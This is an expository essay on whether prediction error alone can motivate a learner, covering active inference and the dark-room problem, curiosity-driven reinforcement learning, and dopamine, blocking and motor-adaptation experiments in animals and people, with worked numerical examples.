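A sensory prediction error contains no information about what a system wants. Two research traditions have still tried to derive motivation from it. In active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent acts to reduce its surprise, and its desires are expectations that it can't easily give up. Researchers who study artificial curiosity do the opposite and reward an agent for encountering things it predicts badly. If either approach worked on its own, a learner could be motivated without a goal to compare its situation with.

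### Expecting to be warm

Active inference belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, which hold that the brain's basic task is to reduce errors in its predictions. It can do this by changing the predictions or by acting to change what it senses. The philosopher Andy Clark, for example, describes a desire for a glass of water as a prediction that one is drinking it now. Drinking the water ends the errors that this prediction produces. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) call this view "anti-Humean" because David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire.

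An agent of this kind chooses between courses of action by calculating the expected free energy of each and taking the lowest:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity, where risk = Σ Q(o) ln(Q(o)/P(o)).

Q(o) is the probability that an outcome o will follow if the agent takes the action, and P(o) is the probability of o that the agent is built to expect. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its sensations if it knew the true state of the world. For instance, a thermometer that showed "warm" or "cold" at random would have an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect thermometer would have none.

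Suppose there is no ambiguity and the agent can either stay where it is or move. Staying gives equal chances of warmth and cold, and moving gives a 0.9 chance of warmth. If the agent's built-in expectation of warmth is 0.9, the risk of staying is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The risk of moving is 0 because the forecast matches the expectation.

| Built-in expectation of warmth | Risk of staying | Risk of moving | Choice |
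|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0 | Move |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | Stay |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | Stay |

The agent makes the same forecasts in every row, and its choice changes only because the built-in expectation changes, so that expectation functions as a goal. Risk compares the situation the agent would be in with the one its design specifies. It is therefore a goal mismatch, although the theory describes both sides of the comparison as predictions.

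Expecting warmth isn't quite the same as wanting as much of it as possible. If a third place were certain to be warm, its risk for the first agent would be ln(1/0.9) = 0.11, so the agent would prefer the place that is sometimes cold. A designer could make the agent choose certain warmth by raising the expectation to 0.999. The certain place would then have a risk of 0.001, and the sometimes cold place a risk of 0.37.

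*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) argues that a predictive architecture requires errors to shrink but doesn't specify which two things are compared to produce them. If the errors are between predicted and actual sensations, the agent only learns to model its data well. If they are between the current state of the world and a desired one, the agent can pursue any goal its designer chooses. The post replies to William Ratoff, who argued that a superintelligent predictive system trained on human behaviour would probably be safe because most people don't try to take over the world. The post agrees that such a system would probably be safe, but only because the system would act like an average human, and argues that anyone is therefore unlikely to build one.

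*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* reports a similar difference within active inference. An agent that minimises free energy without preferences ends up with a good fit between its model and its surroundings. Adding preferences changes this end state, because the agent also acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

### The dark room

Without built-in preferences, an agent that avoids surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) points out that hunger wouldn't necessarily make the agent leave, because hunger in such a room is easy to predict. It quotes the philosopher Colin Klein (2018), who wrote that his prediction would be simple: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

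Friston, Christopher Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that the objection misunderstands surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the reply in formal terms, in which an agent minimises its long-term surprise given its own model of the world. That model may include an inherited aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, so a dark room can be surprising even though nothing in it changes.

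For example, suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among 20 daylight scenes. The surprise of an outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so darkness has a surprise of 4.6 at each moment and each daylight scene has a surprise of 3.0. The animal can reduce its surprise by going outside, even though its sensations vary much more there. A bat's model would presumably give darkness a higher probability.

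This reply works only if the animal doesn't learn too much from the dark room. After a week inside, an ordinary learner would raise its probability for darkness, perhaps to 0.99. Each further moment of darkness would then have a surprise of only 0.01, and the animal would have no reason to leave. To give the animal a reason to leave, the expectation of daylight has to persist despite the evidence. It then behaves less like a prediction than like one of Petersen's defaults, the desires and perceptions that keep returning regardless of what the creature would like.

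*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of related problems instead of a single argument. One of these problems also arises outside the dark room. A thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking can remove the error either by drinking or by predicting that they aren't drinking, which is often easier. Because the prediction is also the desire on this theory, changing the prediction means giving up the desire to drink, a form of thinkful wishing.

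One solution is to make some predictions impossible to revise, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". But Klein objects that people do revise that one, for instance when the water is unsafe or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. If these exceptions were added to the prediction, it would be unclear how knowledge of religious fasts got into a prediction that experience can't change. Sun and Firestone add that, with enough exceptions, the prediction would only describe people's behavior after the fact.

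### Optimistic predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that the brain needs no fixed list of unrevisable predictions. Each prediction has a precision, meaning the confidence the brain gives it, which determines whether the brain revises the prediction or keeps it despite the evidence. Some bodily expectations are very precise from birth, and others gain precision through habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, a political expectation has temporarily become more precise than the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may do badly and lower her expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief.

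Precision determines how far an animal's expectation shifts toward what it senses. Suppose an animal expects a blood sugar level of 5 with a precision of 9, but senses a level of 3 with a precision of 1. The standard method weights each value by its precision, giving an estimate of (9 × 5 + 1 × 3)/10 = 4.8. The estimate stays close to the expectation, and the animal can remove the remaining error by eating. If the two precisions were exchanged, the estimate would be 3.2, much closer to the sensed level.

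But an animal that estimates its blood sugar at 4.8 when it is really 3 has deceived itself, and might plan a journey that it is too weak to finish. The warmth example avoids this problem by using separate probabilities for what the agent forecasts and what it is designed to favour. The agent can then forecast cold accurately and still move to avoid it. However, this means the theory again includes a separate goal, expressed as a probability distribution.

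Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that expectations have to be "optimistic yet sufficiently realistic", and they deny any essential difference between desires and predictions. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone respond that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. An optimistic forecast might be a feast with friends for one person and a day of solitary meditation for an ascetic. They also imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily variable at its expected level. Most people would still leave, so the built-in expectations would have to cover friends and hikes as well as blood sugar.

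Their most telling example is an unwelcome prediction. Someone on the way to a party predicts that they will drink too much, so they take little cash and ask friends to watch them. If predictions cause people to fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now predict it too, should encourage it. A model with separate forecasts and preferences can explain the precautions, because the person expects to drink but prefers to stay sober. A model with only one kind of state needs another way to determine which predictions a person tries to prove wrong.

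*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) offers a different answer to the dark-room problem. An agent that minimises error over the long term should explore, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This explains some exploration without giving the agent a separate desire for friends or hikes. But Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is, and they point to people who replay a favourite song they know by heart, or who take an exciting trip when they are terminally ill. Neither activity seems likely to improve future predictions enough to explain the choice.

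### Whether the theory could be wrong

Sun and Firestone compare self-prediction with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves and play music alone although nobody rewards them for it. When Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves, Chomsky replied that the term "reinforcement" no longer explained anything. Likewise, if the theory says people dance because they predict they won't stay still, it would fit any behaviour.

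Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary psychology is just as open to the charge of triviality, since it explains giving to charity by a desire to be charitable. They add that their theory makes testable claims once someone has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations. That is a fair answer, provided that researchers fix the expectations before they observe the behaviour. Prediction error therefore explains motivation only after someone has supplied the initial expectations, which other theories call basic desires.

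Klein (2020) also objects, in *Predictive Processing*, that sending only errors is inefficient. In standard versions of the theory, the lower levels of the brain send only errors to the higher levels. Klein's example is someone who opens the front door and finds an elephant in the living room. If the error indicated only "wrong", a brain choosing at random among 1,024 equally likely objects would need about 512 guesses on average. If the error gave the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it would carry as much information as a description of the elephant, and the brain would also have had to send the guess down. An error with an intermediate amount of detail, such as a single number for how far off the guess was, would save capacity but require several rounds of guessing.

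Klein accepts that this trade is sometimes worth making, for example in fine motor control and in learning from reward prediction errors. His argument therefore allows for error signals in particular parts of the brain. It counts against the idea that a creature facing a lion should do everything by correcting errors, and he cites a similar warning about regulation from Conant and Ashby.

### Prediction error as the basis of human values

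Some writers on AI alignment have proposed that prediction error could also explain what people value. They describe the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which tries to keep its input close to what it predicts. Small errors feel good and large ones feel bad, so familiar things would feel good and unpredictable people would seem creepy. If the proposal were right, researchers might be able to read people's values from the brain instead of guessing them from behaviour.

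Critics in the online debate that followed asked why people distinguish goals from beliefs at all if both are predictions. Someone who predicts a sunny afternoon plans a picnic that depends on it, while someone who only wants sun pays close attention to the chance of rain and perhaps puts up a tent. Listeners also need to know which one a speaker means, because they would rely on a forecast but not on a wish. The defenders' best answer was that the two feel different because one tends to lead to action. But both beliefs and goals vary in how directly they lead to action. A sudden noise makes people jump because of what they believe, and a hopeless ambition may never lead to anything.

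Another criticism was that a setting that never changes to match the evidence isn't a prediction in any ordinary sense. The theory's main defender largely accepted this and agreed to call such settings "set points", as engineers do for thermostats. This made the theory more plausible but gave up its distinctive feature. A system with set points for blood sugar, social contact and variety would still run on errors, but only some of those errors would concern predictions.

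The critics also doubted that the mechanism would work. If someone freezes one prediction in a network that otherwise keeps learning, the network will probably just hold a false belief that further learning doesn't correct. For the network to plan ahead to make that prediction come true, another part would have to learn from reward, with low error in the frozen part as the reward. One participant argued in partial reply that a brain that recognises the start of "Happy Birthday" is implicitly predicting the next 30 seconds, so its errors aren't only about the present. This doesn't explain how the brain would choose between two plans.

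Competent behaviour is also weak evidence for the theory. Any agent that has learned how to get what it wants will repeat itself, so it will look as if it wants predictability. Someone who eats the same five meals every week, for example, may like those meals and not care whether they are familiar.

### Rewarding surprise

Engineers who need their agents to explore usually reward them for prediction errors. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with first turning this kind of curiosity into a computational mechanism, in 1991. In his design, a predictor learns what will happen and an actor chooses actions. The actor gets a reward when the predictor is wrong, so it seeks out situations where the predictor has something to learn. The same error therefore trains the predictor to reduce it and the actor to increase it.

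Baldassarre compares curiosity with hunger. Hunger measures resources in the body, and it goes away after a meal and comes back later. Curiosity about a particular fact measures knowledge in the brain, and it usually disappears for good once the animal has learned the fact. Curiosity's benefit comes later, when the animal uses what it has learned to get food or avoid danger. This delay makes curiosity rewards hard to evaluate, so Baldassarre recommends evaluating them in two stages. In one competition that used this design, a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first played with objects without any task, and then had to recreate particular arrangements of them.

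In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in dozens of video games and other simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward. The agents often scored well in the games, although they weren't rewarded for points. A likely reason is that losing a life returns a player to the start of the game, which the agent can already predict, while staying alive leads to new scenes. The designers of games like these have already linked novelty with success.

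Burda and colleagues also put an agent rewarded for prediction error in a maze with a television, and gave it an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so the television kept producing reward, and the agent learned to reach the end of the maze far more slowly. An agent that seeks error can therefore get stuck where learning is impossible, which is the reverse of the dark room problem, in which an agent that avoids error can get stuck where there is nothing to learn.

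### Learning progress

An agent can avoid this trap if its reward is the rate at which its errors fall. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, credits Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues with an agent of this kind in 2007, which looked for situations where it expected its squared error to decrease. Suppose an agent can visit a puzzle or a television that shows 0 or 1 at random. The best forecast for the television is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. The error on the puzzle falls with practice:

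| Visit | Error on the puzzle | Error on the television | Fall in puzzle error by the next visit | Fall in television error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error leaves the puzzle for the television on the third visit and never goes back. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error stays with the puzzle until it has solved it. After that, neither activity offers any reward, so the agent is free to look for something else. Schillaci's robot behaved similarly, favouring goals that it was quickly getting better at reaching.

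The improvement is harder to measure than it appears in the table. A real agent has to estimate it from a few noisy errors, and a short run of lucky guesses about the television can look like progress. Gershman describes this noise as the main difficulty. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried one way to reduce the noise, which was to have the agent predict its own actions instead of everything it sees, so that it can ignore changes unrelated to its actions. But that wouldn't remove the problem in Burda's maze, because the agent's own action changed the channel.

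Learning progress is a comparison between an earlier error and a later one, but neither error has to involve a goal. The agent improves its knowledge without representing how much it ought to know. Some methods don't need a prediction either. For example, an agent could count its visits to each place and give itself a reward of 1 for the first visit, 1/2 for the second and so on. Baldassarre places such counting methods outside the main class of curiosity mechanisms because they measure how often something has happened, not how well the agent knows it. They still make an agent explore, so curious behaviour doesn't prove that the agent has an error signal.

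### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Gershman applies the idea to the choice of goals, proposing that an agent should pick the goal from which it expects the largest total of future reward prediction errors. Better-than-expected rewards count as positive errors and worse-than-expected ones as negative. He calls such a standard a subjective function because it depends on what the particular agent has already learned. An agent that instead picked the goal with the highest expected reward would keep returning to the nearest easy one.

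The total is simpler than it sounds. In the corridor example, the rat ran from the start to a bend and then to 10 pellets of food, and after one run it predicted 0 at the start and 5 at the bend. If those predictions stay fixed, the next run produces an error of 5 at the bend and another 5 at the food. They add up to 10, which is the actual reward minus the prediction at the start. In general, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

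U = V − V̂,

where V is the reward the agent would really get from its present position and V̂ is its current prediction. Once the rat predicts 10 at the start, U is 0 and the corridor no longer attracts it, even if it is still hungry. To keep some interest in food, Gershman adds a weight α between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises V − (1 − α)V̂. Four imaginary goals show the effect:

| Goal | V | V̂ | Expected surprise (α = 0) | Mixed score (α = 0.5) |
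|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar path | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Half-learned climb | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hopeless jump | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Overrated short cut | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 | −0.05 |

With either setting the agent practises the climb. Once it learns to predict the climb correctly, the mixed score for that goal falls to 0.30 and the agent returns to the familiar path. The sign of the error also matters, because an agent that sought large errors of any kind would choose the disappointing short cut as readily as the climb. Gershman warns that such agents may spend a lot of time in unpleasant states.

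The main difficulty is that the agent doesn't know V. If it did, it could correct V̂ at once and expect no surprise from any goal. It therefore has to estimate how wrong its predictions tend to be in some other way, perhaps from a record of past errors. Gershman cites an algorithm by Parker and Sheppard that learns an expected error for each action, but he says his own framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. He leaves simulations of how well the framework covers a large set of goals to later work.

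Gershman also argues that the standard is hard to cheat. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon predict all the rewards, and the surprises would stop. Keeping expectations low seems a better way to cheat. If the agent's estimate V̂ stayed at 0 for the familiar path, it would be pleasantly surprised each time and might never try anything else. He replies that inflating errors by learning slowly would reduce the rewards an agent actually gets. This is plausible, but it depends on how much weight α gives to those rewards.

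Gershman supports the proposal with several findings. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that delivered food half the time to one that always delivered it, when coloured lights signalled the result in advance. On his account, they underestimated the reward and so could look forward to good surprises. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests, which he attributes to excessive optimism. The same formula fits both cases because it allows for either bias. He does offer some independent support for the pigeons' pessimism. They make this choice mainly when the food comes long after the light, and long delays should make their estimates less accurate. A stronger test would measure the expectations before the choice.

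### Whether to seek error or avoid it

*Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) describes an agent that receives no external reward and is penalized for its own prediction error. The agent moved through a grid with three zones that differed only in how noisy its observations were (0.6, 0.3 and 0.05). Each of the 200 episodes began in the middle zone and lasted 240 steps. At first the agent wandered through all three zones, but by the last 20 episodes it spent nearly all its time in the least noisy one.

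Pae used this preference as a starting point for studying a slowly changing internal state that might serve as the agent's perspective on its world. When Pae repeatedly swapped the noise levels of the outer zones, that state changed gradually and followed a different path depending on the direction of the swap, while a measure of how random the agent's choices were showed little such difference. The training results also bear on the dark room. An agent that avoided error and had no expectation about where it should be went to the place with the least to notice and stayed there. Staying did it no harm because it had no body to feed.

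The agent acquired a stable preference without a represented goal, but it needed a rule for whether errors should make an action more or less likely. In the formula Pae prints for updating the agent's policy, that rule has the wrong sign. An action with a cost of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.3 would become more likely, so the agent would learn to seek error. The text and the results both indicate that the working program did the opposite. The sign therefore determines whether the agent avoids noise or stays at the television. Petersen found the same gap with Erin and Fred, where a monitor could register failed predictions without determining what to do about them.

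Other choices matter too. Suppose an agent has access to three rooms: one where nothing happens, one with a puzzle it can solve, and one full of random static.

| What the agent tries to do | Where it ends up | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce prediction error | The empty room | The direction, and which sensations to predict |
| Meet prediction error | The room with static | The direction, and which sensations to predict |
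| Make its errors fall quickly | The puzzle, until it solves it | How to measure progress, and over what period |
| Get more reward than it predicts | Any room with a goal it underrates | The possible goals, the discount on later surprises and α |
| Match a built-in expectation | Whichever room it expects | The expectation, and how firmly the agent holds it |

The agents in the last two rows need something like a represented goal. Gershman's agent chooses from a set of possible goals, and the agent in the last row has a built-in expectation. The first three agents show that prediction error can move an agent to act and learn without a represented goal, but whether they do anything useful depends on how their surroundings happen to reward calm, novelty or improvement. A curious agent does well in a video game because someone designed the game to reward exploration, but an animal with the same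 drive and no hunger would keep exploring interesting surroundings without eating and would starve.

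## Experiments on animals and people

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain provide the best-known evidence that animals compute an error when they learn. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that were learning simple tasks, such as pressing a lever for a reward when a green light came on. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the reward arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired in a burst when the light came on and no longer responded to the expected reward. If the reward did not arrive, they fired less than usual when it was due.

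Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that the temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review, 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments followed this pattern. The pattern fits a reward prediction error better than a goal mismatch. A thirsty monkey needs water just as much whether or not it expects the next drop of juice, but its dopamine neurons respond only to a drop it didn't expect. The recordings are weaker evidence against a sensory prediction error, because an unexpected drop of juice is a surprising taste as well as a reward.

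### Blocking

A procedure called blocking tests whether learning depends on surprise. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts one drop of sucrose. An experimenter then turns on a light together with the tone and gives the same single drop. If learning only required the light and the sucrose to occur together, as in Hebbian learning, the rat would learn that the light predicts sucrose. If learning depends on reward prediction errors, the rat should not learn this, because it already expects the drop and the error is zero. In experiments, rats learn much less about the light than they would without the earlier training on the tone.

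Monkeys' dopamine neurons behave as this explanation requires. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they fired in a burst when a reward followed a blocked stimulus and didn't respond when no reward followed. But these recordings show only a correlation, and the neurons might signal an error that the brain computes and uses elsewhere. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that researchers couldn't test this properly until they could control dopamine neurons at precise moments. They can now do so with optogenetics, which genetically modifies chosen neurons to respond to light from an implanted fibre.

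Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method on 28 rats. The rats first spent about two weeks learning that a sound meant sucrose was available at a port in the wall. For four more days, a light flashed along with the sound, and the sucrose stayed the same. In one group, the researchers activated dopamine neurons for a second each time the sucrose arrived, when those neurons would normally have stayed quiet. The next day they presented the light alone, with no sucrose and no stimulation.

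On the first trial, the stimulated rats spent more time at the port than two control groups. Rats in one control group received the same laser light but lacked the protein that made their neurons respond to it. Rats in the other were stimulated, but between trials. The effect was brief. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

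Steinberg and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of error. They took 31 rats that had learned to expect sucrose and replaced it with water, and later with nothing. Rats usually stop visiting the port when this happens. Rats that received three seconds of dopamine stimulation whenever the sucrose should have come kept visiting much more than the others, and a day later, without stimulation, they still went to the port faster. They didn't respond quite as much as before the change, perhaps because the stimulation only partly cancelled the usual drop in dopamine neurons' firing.

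The researchers tested whether the stimulation made the sucrose itself more valuable by pairing the stimulation with one of two equally popular flavours, and the rats' preference didn't change. However, the rats would also poke their noses into a hole just to receive the stimulation, so it can act as a reward. It is therefore hard to be sure whether the stimulation imitated an error or caused a real one by adding an extra reward. In either case, the rats learned about the light because something exceeded what the sound had led them to expect.

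The experiment separates reward prediction error from goal mismatch fairly well, because paired and control rats were equally hungry and got the same sucrose, so they were equally far from any goal concerning food. It shows that a well-timed burst of dopamine is enough to produce learning, but not that learning needs one.

Competition for attention might also explain blocking, since the tone could hold the animal's attention so well that it hardly notices the light. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) describes a test in crickets that uses a single cue. In the version with rewards, crickets smelled an odour before receiving water while a drug blocked octopamine, a chemical that seems to do for them what dopamine does for mammals. They didn't learn to respond to the odour, either then or when they later received the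 same training without the drug. A prediction-error theory can explain this if the crickets had come to expect the water during the drugged sessions, so that it no longer surprised them. Competition for attention can't explain it because there was no second cue.

### The brain's response to mistakes

People who press the wrong button in a fast task often know it immediately. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, that peaks about 80 milliseconds after the press. A similar response appears about 250 milliseconds after someone sees feedback that they were wrong. Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that both responses occur when a drop in dopamine signals to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, that events are going worse than expected.

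Fifteen people saw pictures on a screen and pressed one of two buttons within 600 milliseconds. Each press won or lost them a cent. For some pictures, one button always won and the other always lost. For others, the computer chose the outcome at random. One further picture always brought a win and another always a loss, whichever button the person pressed. The participants had to learn these rules by trial and error, with new pictures in each of ten blocks. Their accuracy on the pictures with a right answer rose from 68 per cent in the first half of a block to 79 per cent in the second.

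The table gives the average size of the error response in microvolts, calculated as the difference between losing and winning trials.

| What determined the outcome | After the press | After the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The button pressed | −6.4 | −1.5 |
| Chance | −0.4 | −4.1 |
| The picture | −1.7 | −2.6 |

The response therefore came at the first moment a person could tell that they were going to lose. If the button determined the outcome, that moment was the button press, and the response after the press grew relative to the response after feedback as people learned the rule. If chance determined the outcome, they couldn't tell until they got the feedback. Similarly, a monkey's dopamine response moves from the reward to the light.

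The picture that always led to a loss helps to separate a goal mismatch from a reward prediction error. Losing a cent goes against the person's goal every time, but a person who has learned the picture's meaning expects the loss. The smaller response to feedback in this condition fits a reward prediction error better, though not perfectly. Holroyd and Coles' simulation predicted that the responses would almost disappear by the end of a block, but about 3.1 microvolts remained after the press and 1.5 after the feedback.

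Another experiment suggests that the error response reflects a goal mismatch. People had to respond with a specific finger of one hand, and the error response was largest when they got both the finger and the hand wrong. If every wrong press carries the same penalty, a reward prediction error shouldn't depend on how wrong the movement was, unless people are more certain they have made a mistake when the mistake is bigger. A comparison between the intended and actual movements would explain the result more directly.

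Scalp recordings can't show whether the brain response causes any learning. Holroyd and Coles cite evidence from monkeys that stopped switching to a better response after their reward shrank when researchers temporarily silenced part of the anterior cingulate. This suggests that the region helps animals change their behavior after disappointing outcomes, though it could do so without computing the error itself.

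### Adapting away from the target

Researchers can put a person's goal in conflict with what their movements lead them to expect by making a computer cursor move in a different direction from the hand that controls it. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) had 18 people bend their wrists to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets spaced 45 degrees apart. The researchers then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. After people in one group had made two failed attempts, the researchers explained the rotation and told them to aim at the next target clockwise, so that the rotation would carry the cursor to the correct one.

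The trick worked immediately, and errors fell almost to zero. But as people kept using it, they missed the target by more and more, always in the direction of the neighbouring target they were aiming at. At first there was no goal mismatch, because the cursor was hitting the target. But there was a sensory prediction error of 45 degrees, because a hand that aims at the neighbouring target normally sends the cursor there. Suppose the motor system corrects 10 degrees of this error by moving the hand further clockwise. The sensory prediction error falls to 35 degrees, and the cursor now misses the target by 10. Correcting the prediction error, which the participants hadn't noticed, therefore created a target error that frustrated them.

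Later tests confirmed that the participants had adapted. When the researchers told them to stop using the trick and aim straight at the target, they missed by an average of 19 degrees instead of 45. After the researchers turned off the rotation, the participants missed in the other direction. People who used the trick with no rotation showed no aftereffect. A second group, who faced the rotation without any trick, adapted at about the same rate over the first 24 movements, so hitting the target didn't seem to slow adaptation at first.

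This is the clearest case of a person learning from an error other than a failure to reach their goal. But goals still influence behaviour in the task. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) gave people longer to practise, and the participants eventually adjusted their aim to stop the misses from growing. One common interpretation is that goal mismatch changes the strategy, while sensory prediction error changes the automatic control of movement.

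Taylor and Ivry also found that the drift was much smaller when there were no landmarks to aim at, so the motor system may have adopted the neighbouring target as its own goal. If so, the 45-degree difference was also a mismatch with a goal, but one the person had only as a means of hitting the real target. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that task errors drive both the automatic and the deliberate process. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* proposes instead that people adapt by bringing the felt position of the hand back into line with where it was supposed to go. On both accounts, the participants' conscious goal of hitting the real target does not explain why they drifted away from it.

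### An error that carries no value

Some dopamine neurons seem to signal an error that isn't about reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. Dopamine in the lower front part responded to rewards in the usual way, but dopamine in the tail, at the back, rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording and hardly changed when the reward came.

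Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the tail's signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse's brain predicts a right turn with a strength of 0.2 and the mouse turns right, the error is 0.8. After many right turns in response to the same sound, the prediction might reach 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. The recordings matched this account in several ways:

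- The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved.
- It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made after the same sound.
- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mouse had less reason to predict its own turn.
- It didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

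To test whether the signal affects learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain as the mice made their choices. Over the session, the mice increasingly favoured the opposite side. They weren't more likely to choose it on the trials with stimulation, so the stimulation changed what they learned instead of making them turn. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid places where they received it. Nine mice whose dopamine supply to the tail had been removed learned more slowly than five control mice and never performed as well.

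This evidence is unusually complete because recording, stimulation and removal all point to the same signal. But the signal isn't enough on its own to learn a task. In a simulation, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random because it repeated its earlier choices. A learner with reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. Mice may also use the two signals for different parts of learning. Silencing the tail had little effect early in training but consistently affected their choices once they were right more than 65 per cent of the time.

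An action prediction error is none of the three kinds of signal in the example of the rat and its pellets. It is closest to a sensory prediction error, but it concerns the animal's own behaviour. It also counts against Petersen's third step, that feedback has to measure how far the learner is from where it should be. The error in the tail of the striatum is as large for an unexpected mistake as for an unexpected success, yet it helps a mouse learn. Petersen could reply that it helps only because another signal has already made the mouse more likely to choose the right action.

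### Other interpretations of dopamine

Besides errors about actions, dopamine may signal errors in predicting events that have no reward value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, studied rats in a task called sensory preconditioning. For example, rats first hear a click followed by a tone, with no reward, and later learn that the tone means food. If they then look for food when they hear the click, they must have learned that the click predicts the tone before either sound had any value. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues during the first stage and errors in predicting reward later.

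This is a correlation, but earlier experiments that manipulated dopamine support it. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, concluded that rats need brief dopamine signals to learn links between neutral events, and that these signals can also create such links. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which stimulating dopamine neurons did not make earlier cues valuable in themselves. The rats learned which event followed each cue, whether or not that event was a reward. So the rats in the blocking experiment may have learned that the light goes with sucrose, not just that the light is good. In that case, the burst of dopamine would have acted more like a sensory prediction error.

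A more radical proposal is that dopamine doesn't signal a prediction error. In most theories of reward learning, an animal learns prospectively, by estimating how likely a reward is after a cue. An animal could also learn retrospectively, by noticing how often a cue came before a reward. Suppose a bell rings 20 times and food arrives 5 times, always just after a bell. The prospective probability, that food follows a bell, is 1 in 4, and the retrospective probability, that a bell came before food, is 1. The animal can calculate the prospective probability by multiplying the retrospective one by the number of rewards and dividing by the number of bells, which gives 1 × 5/20, or 1 in 4.

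Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine indicates which events are likely to be causes of reward. They compared this model with the temporal-difference account in eight tests and reported that in every animal, all eight results fitted their model and challenged the other one. In their model, the animal still compares how often a cue comes before rewards with how often it occurs overall, and the cue counts as a likely cause only if the first frequency is higher. Neither frequency is an expected reward or a goal.

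Defenders of reward prediction error answered with a test by Qian and colleagues. An animal learns that a bell predicts food, and the experimenters then give extra food without the bell, sometimes announced by a light and sometimes unannounced. If there are as many extra rewards as original ones, the share of rewards that follow a bell falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases, so a simple retrospective learner should lose the same amount of interest in the bell. A prospective learner should lose more interest when the extra food is unannounced, because it comes to expect food even without the bell. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards reduced interest in the bell more than announced ones did.

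*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) responds that the animals may have treated the bell and the light as similar. If so, every announced reward would still follow the same general kind of cue, which would protect what the animals had learned about the bell. This is possible, but it adds an assumption that would need a separate test, such as whether animals that know about the bell respond to the light the first time they encounter it.

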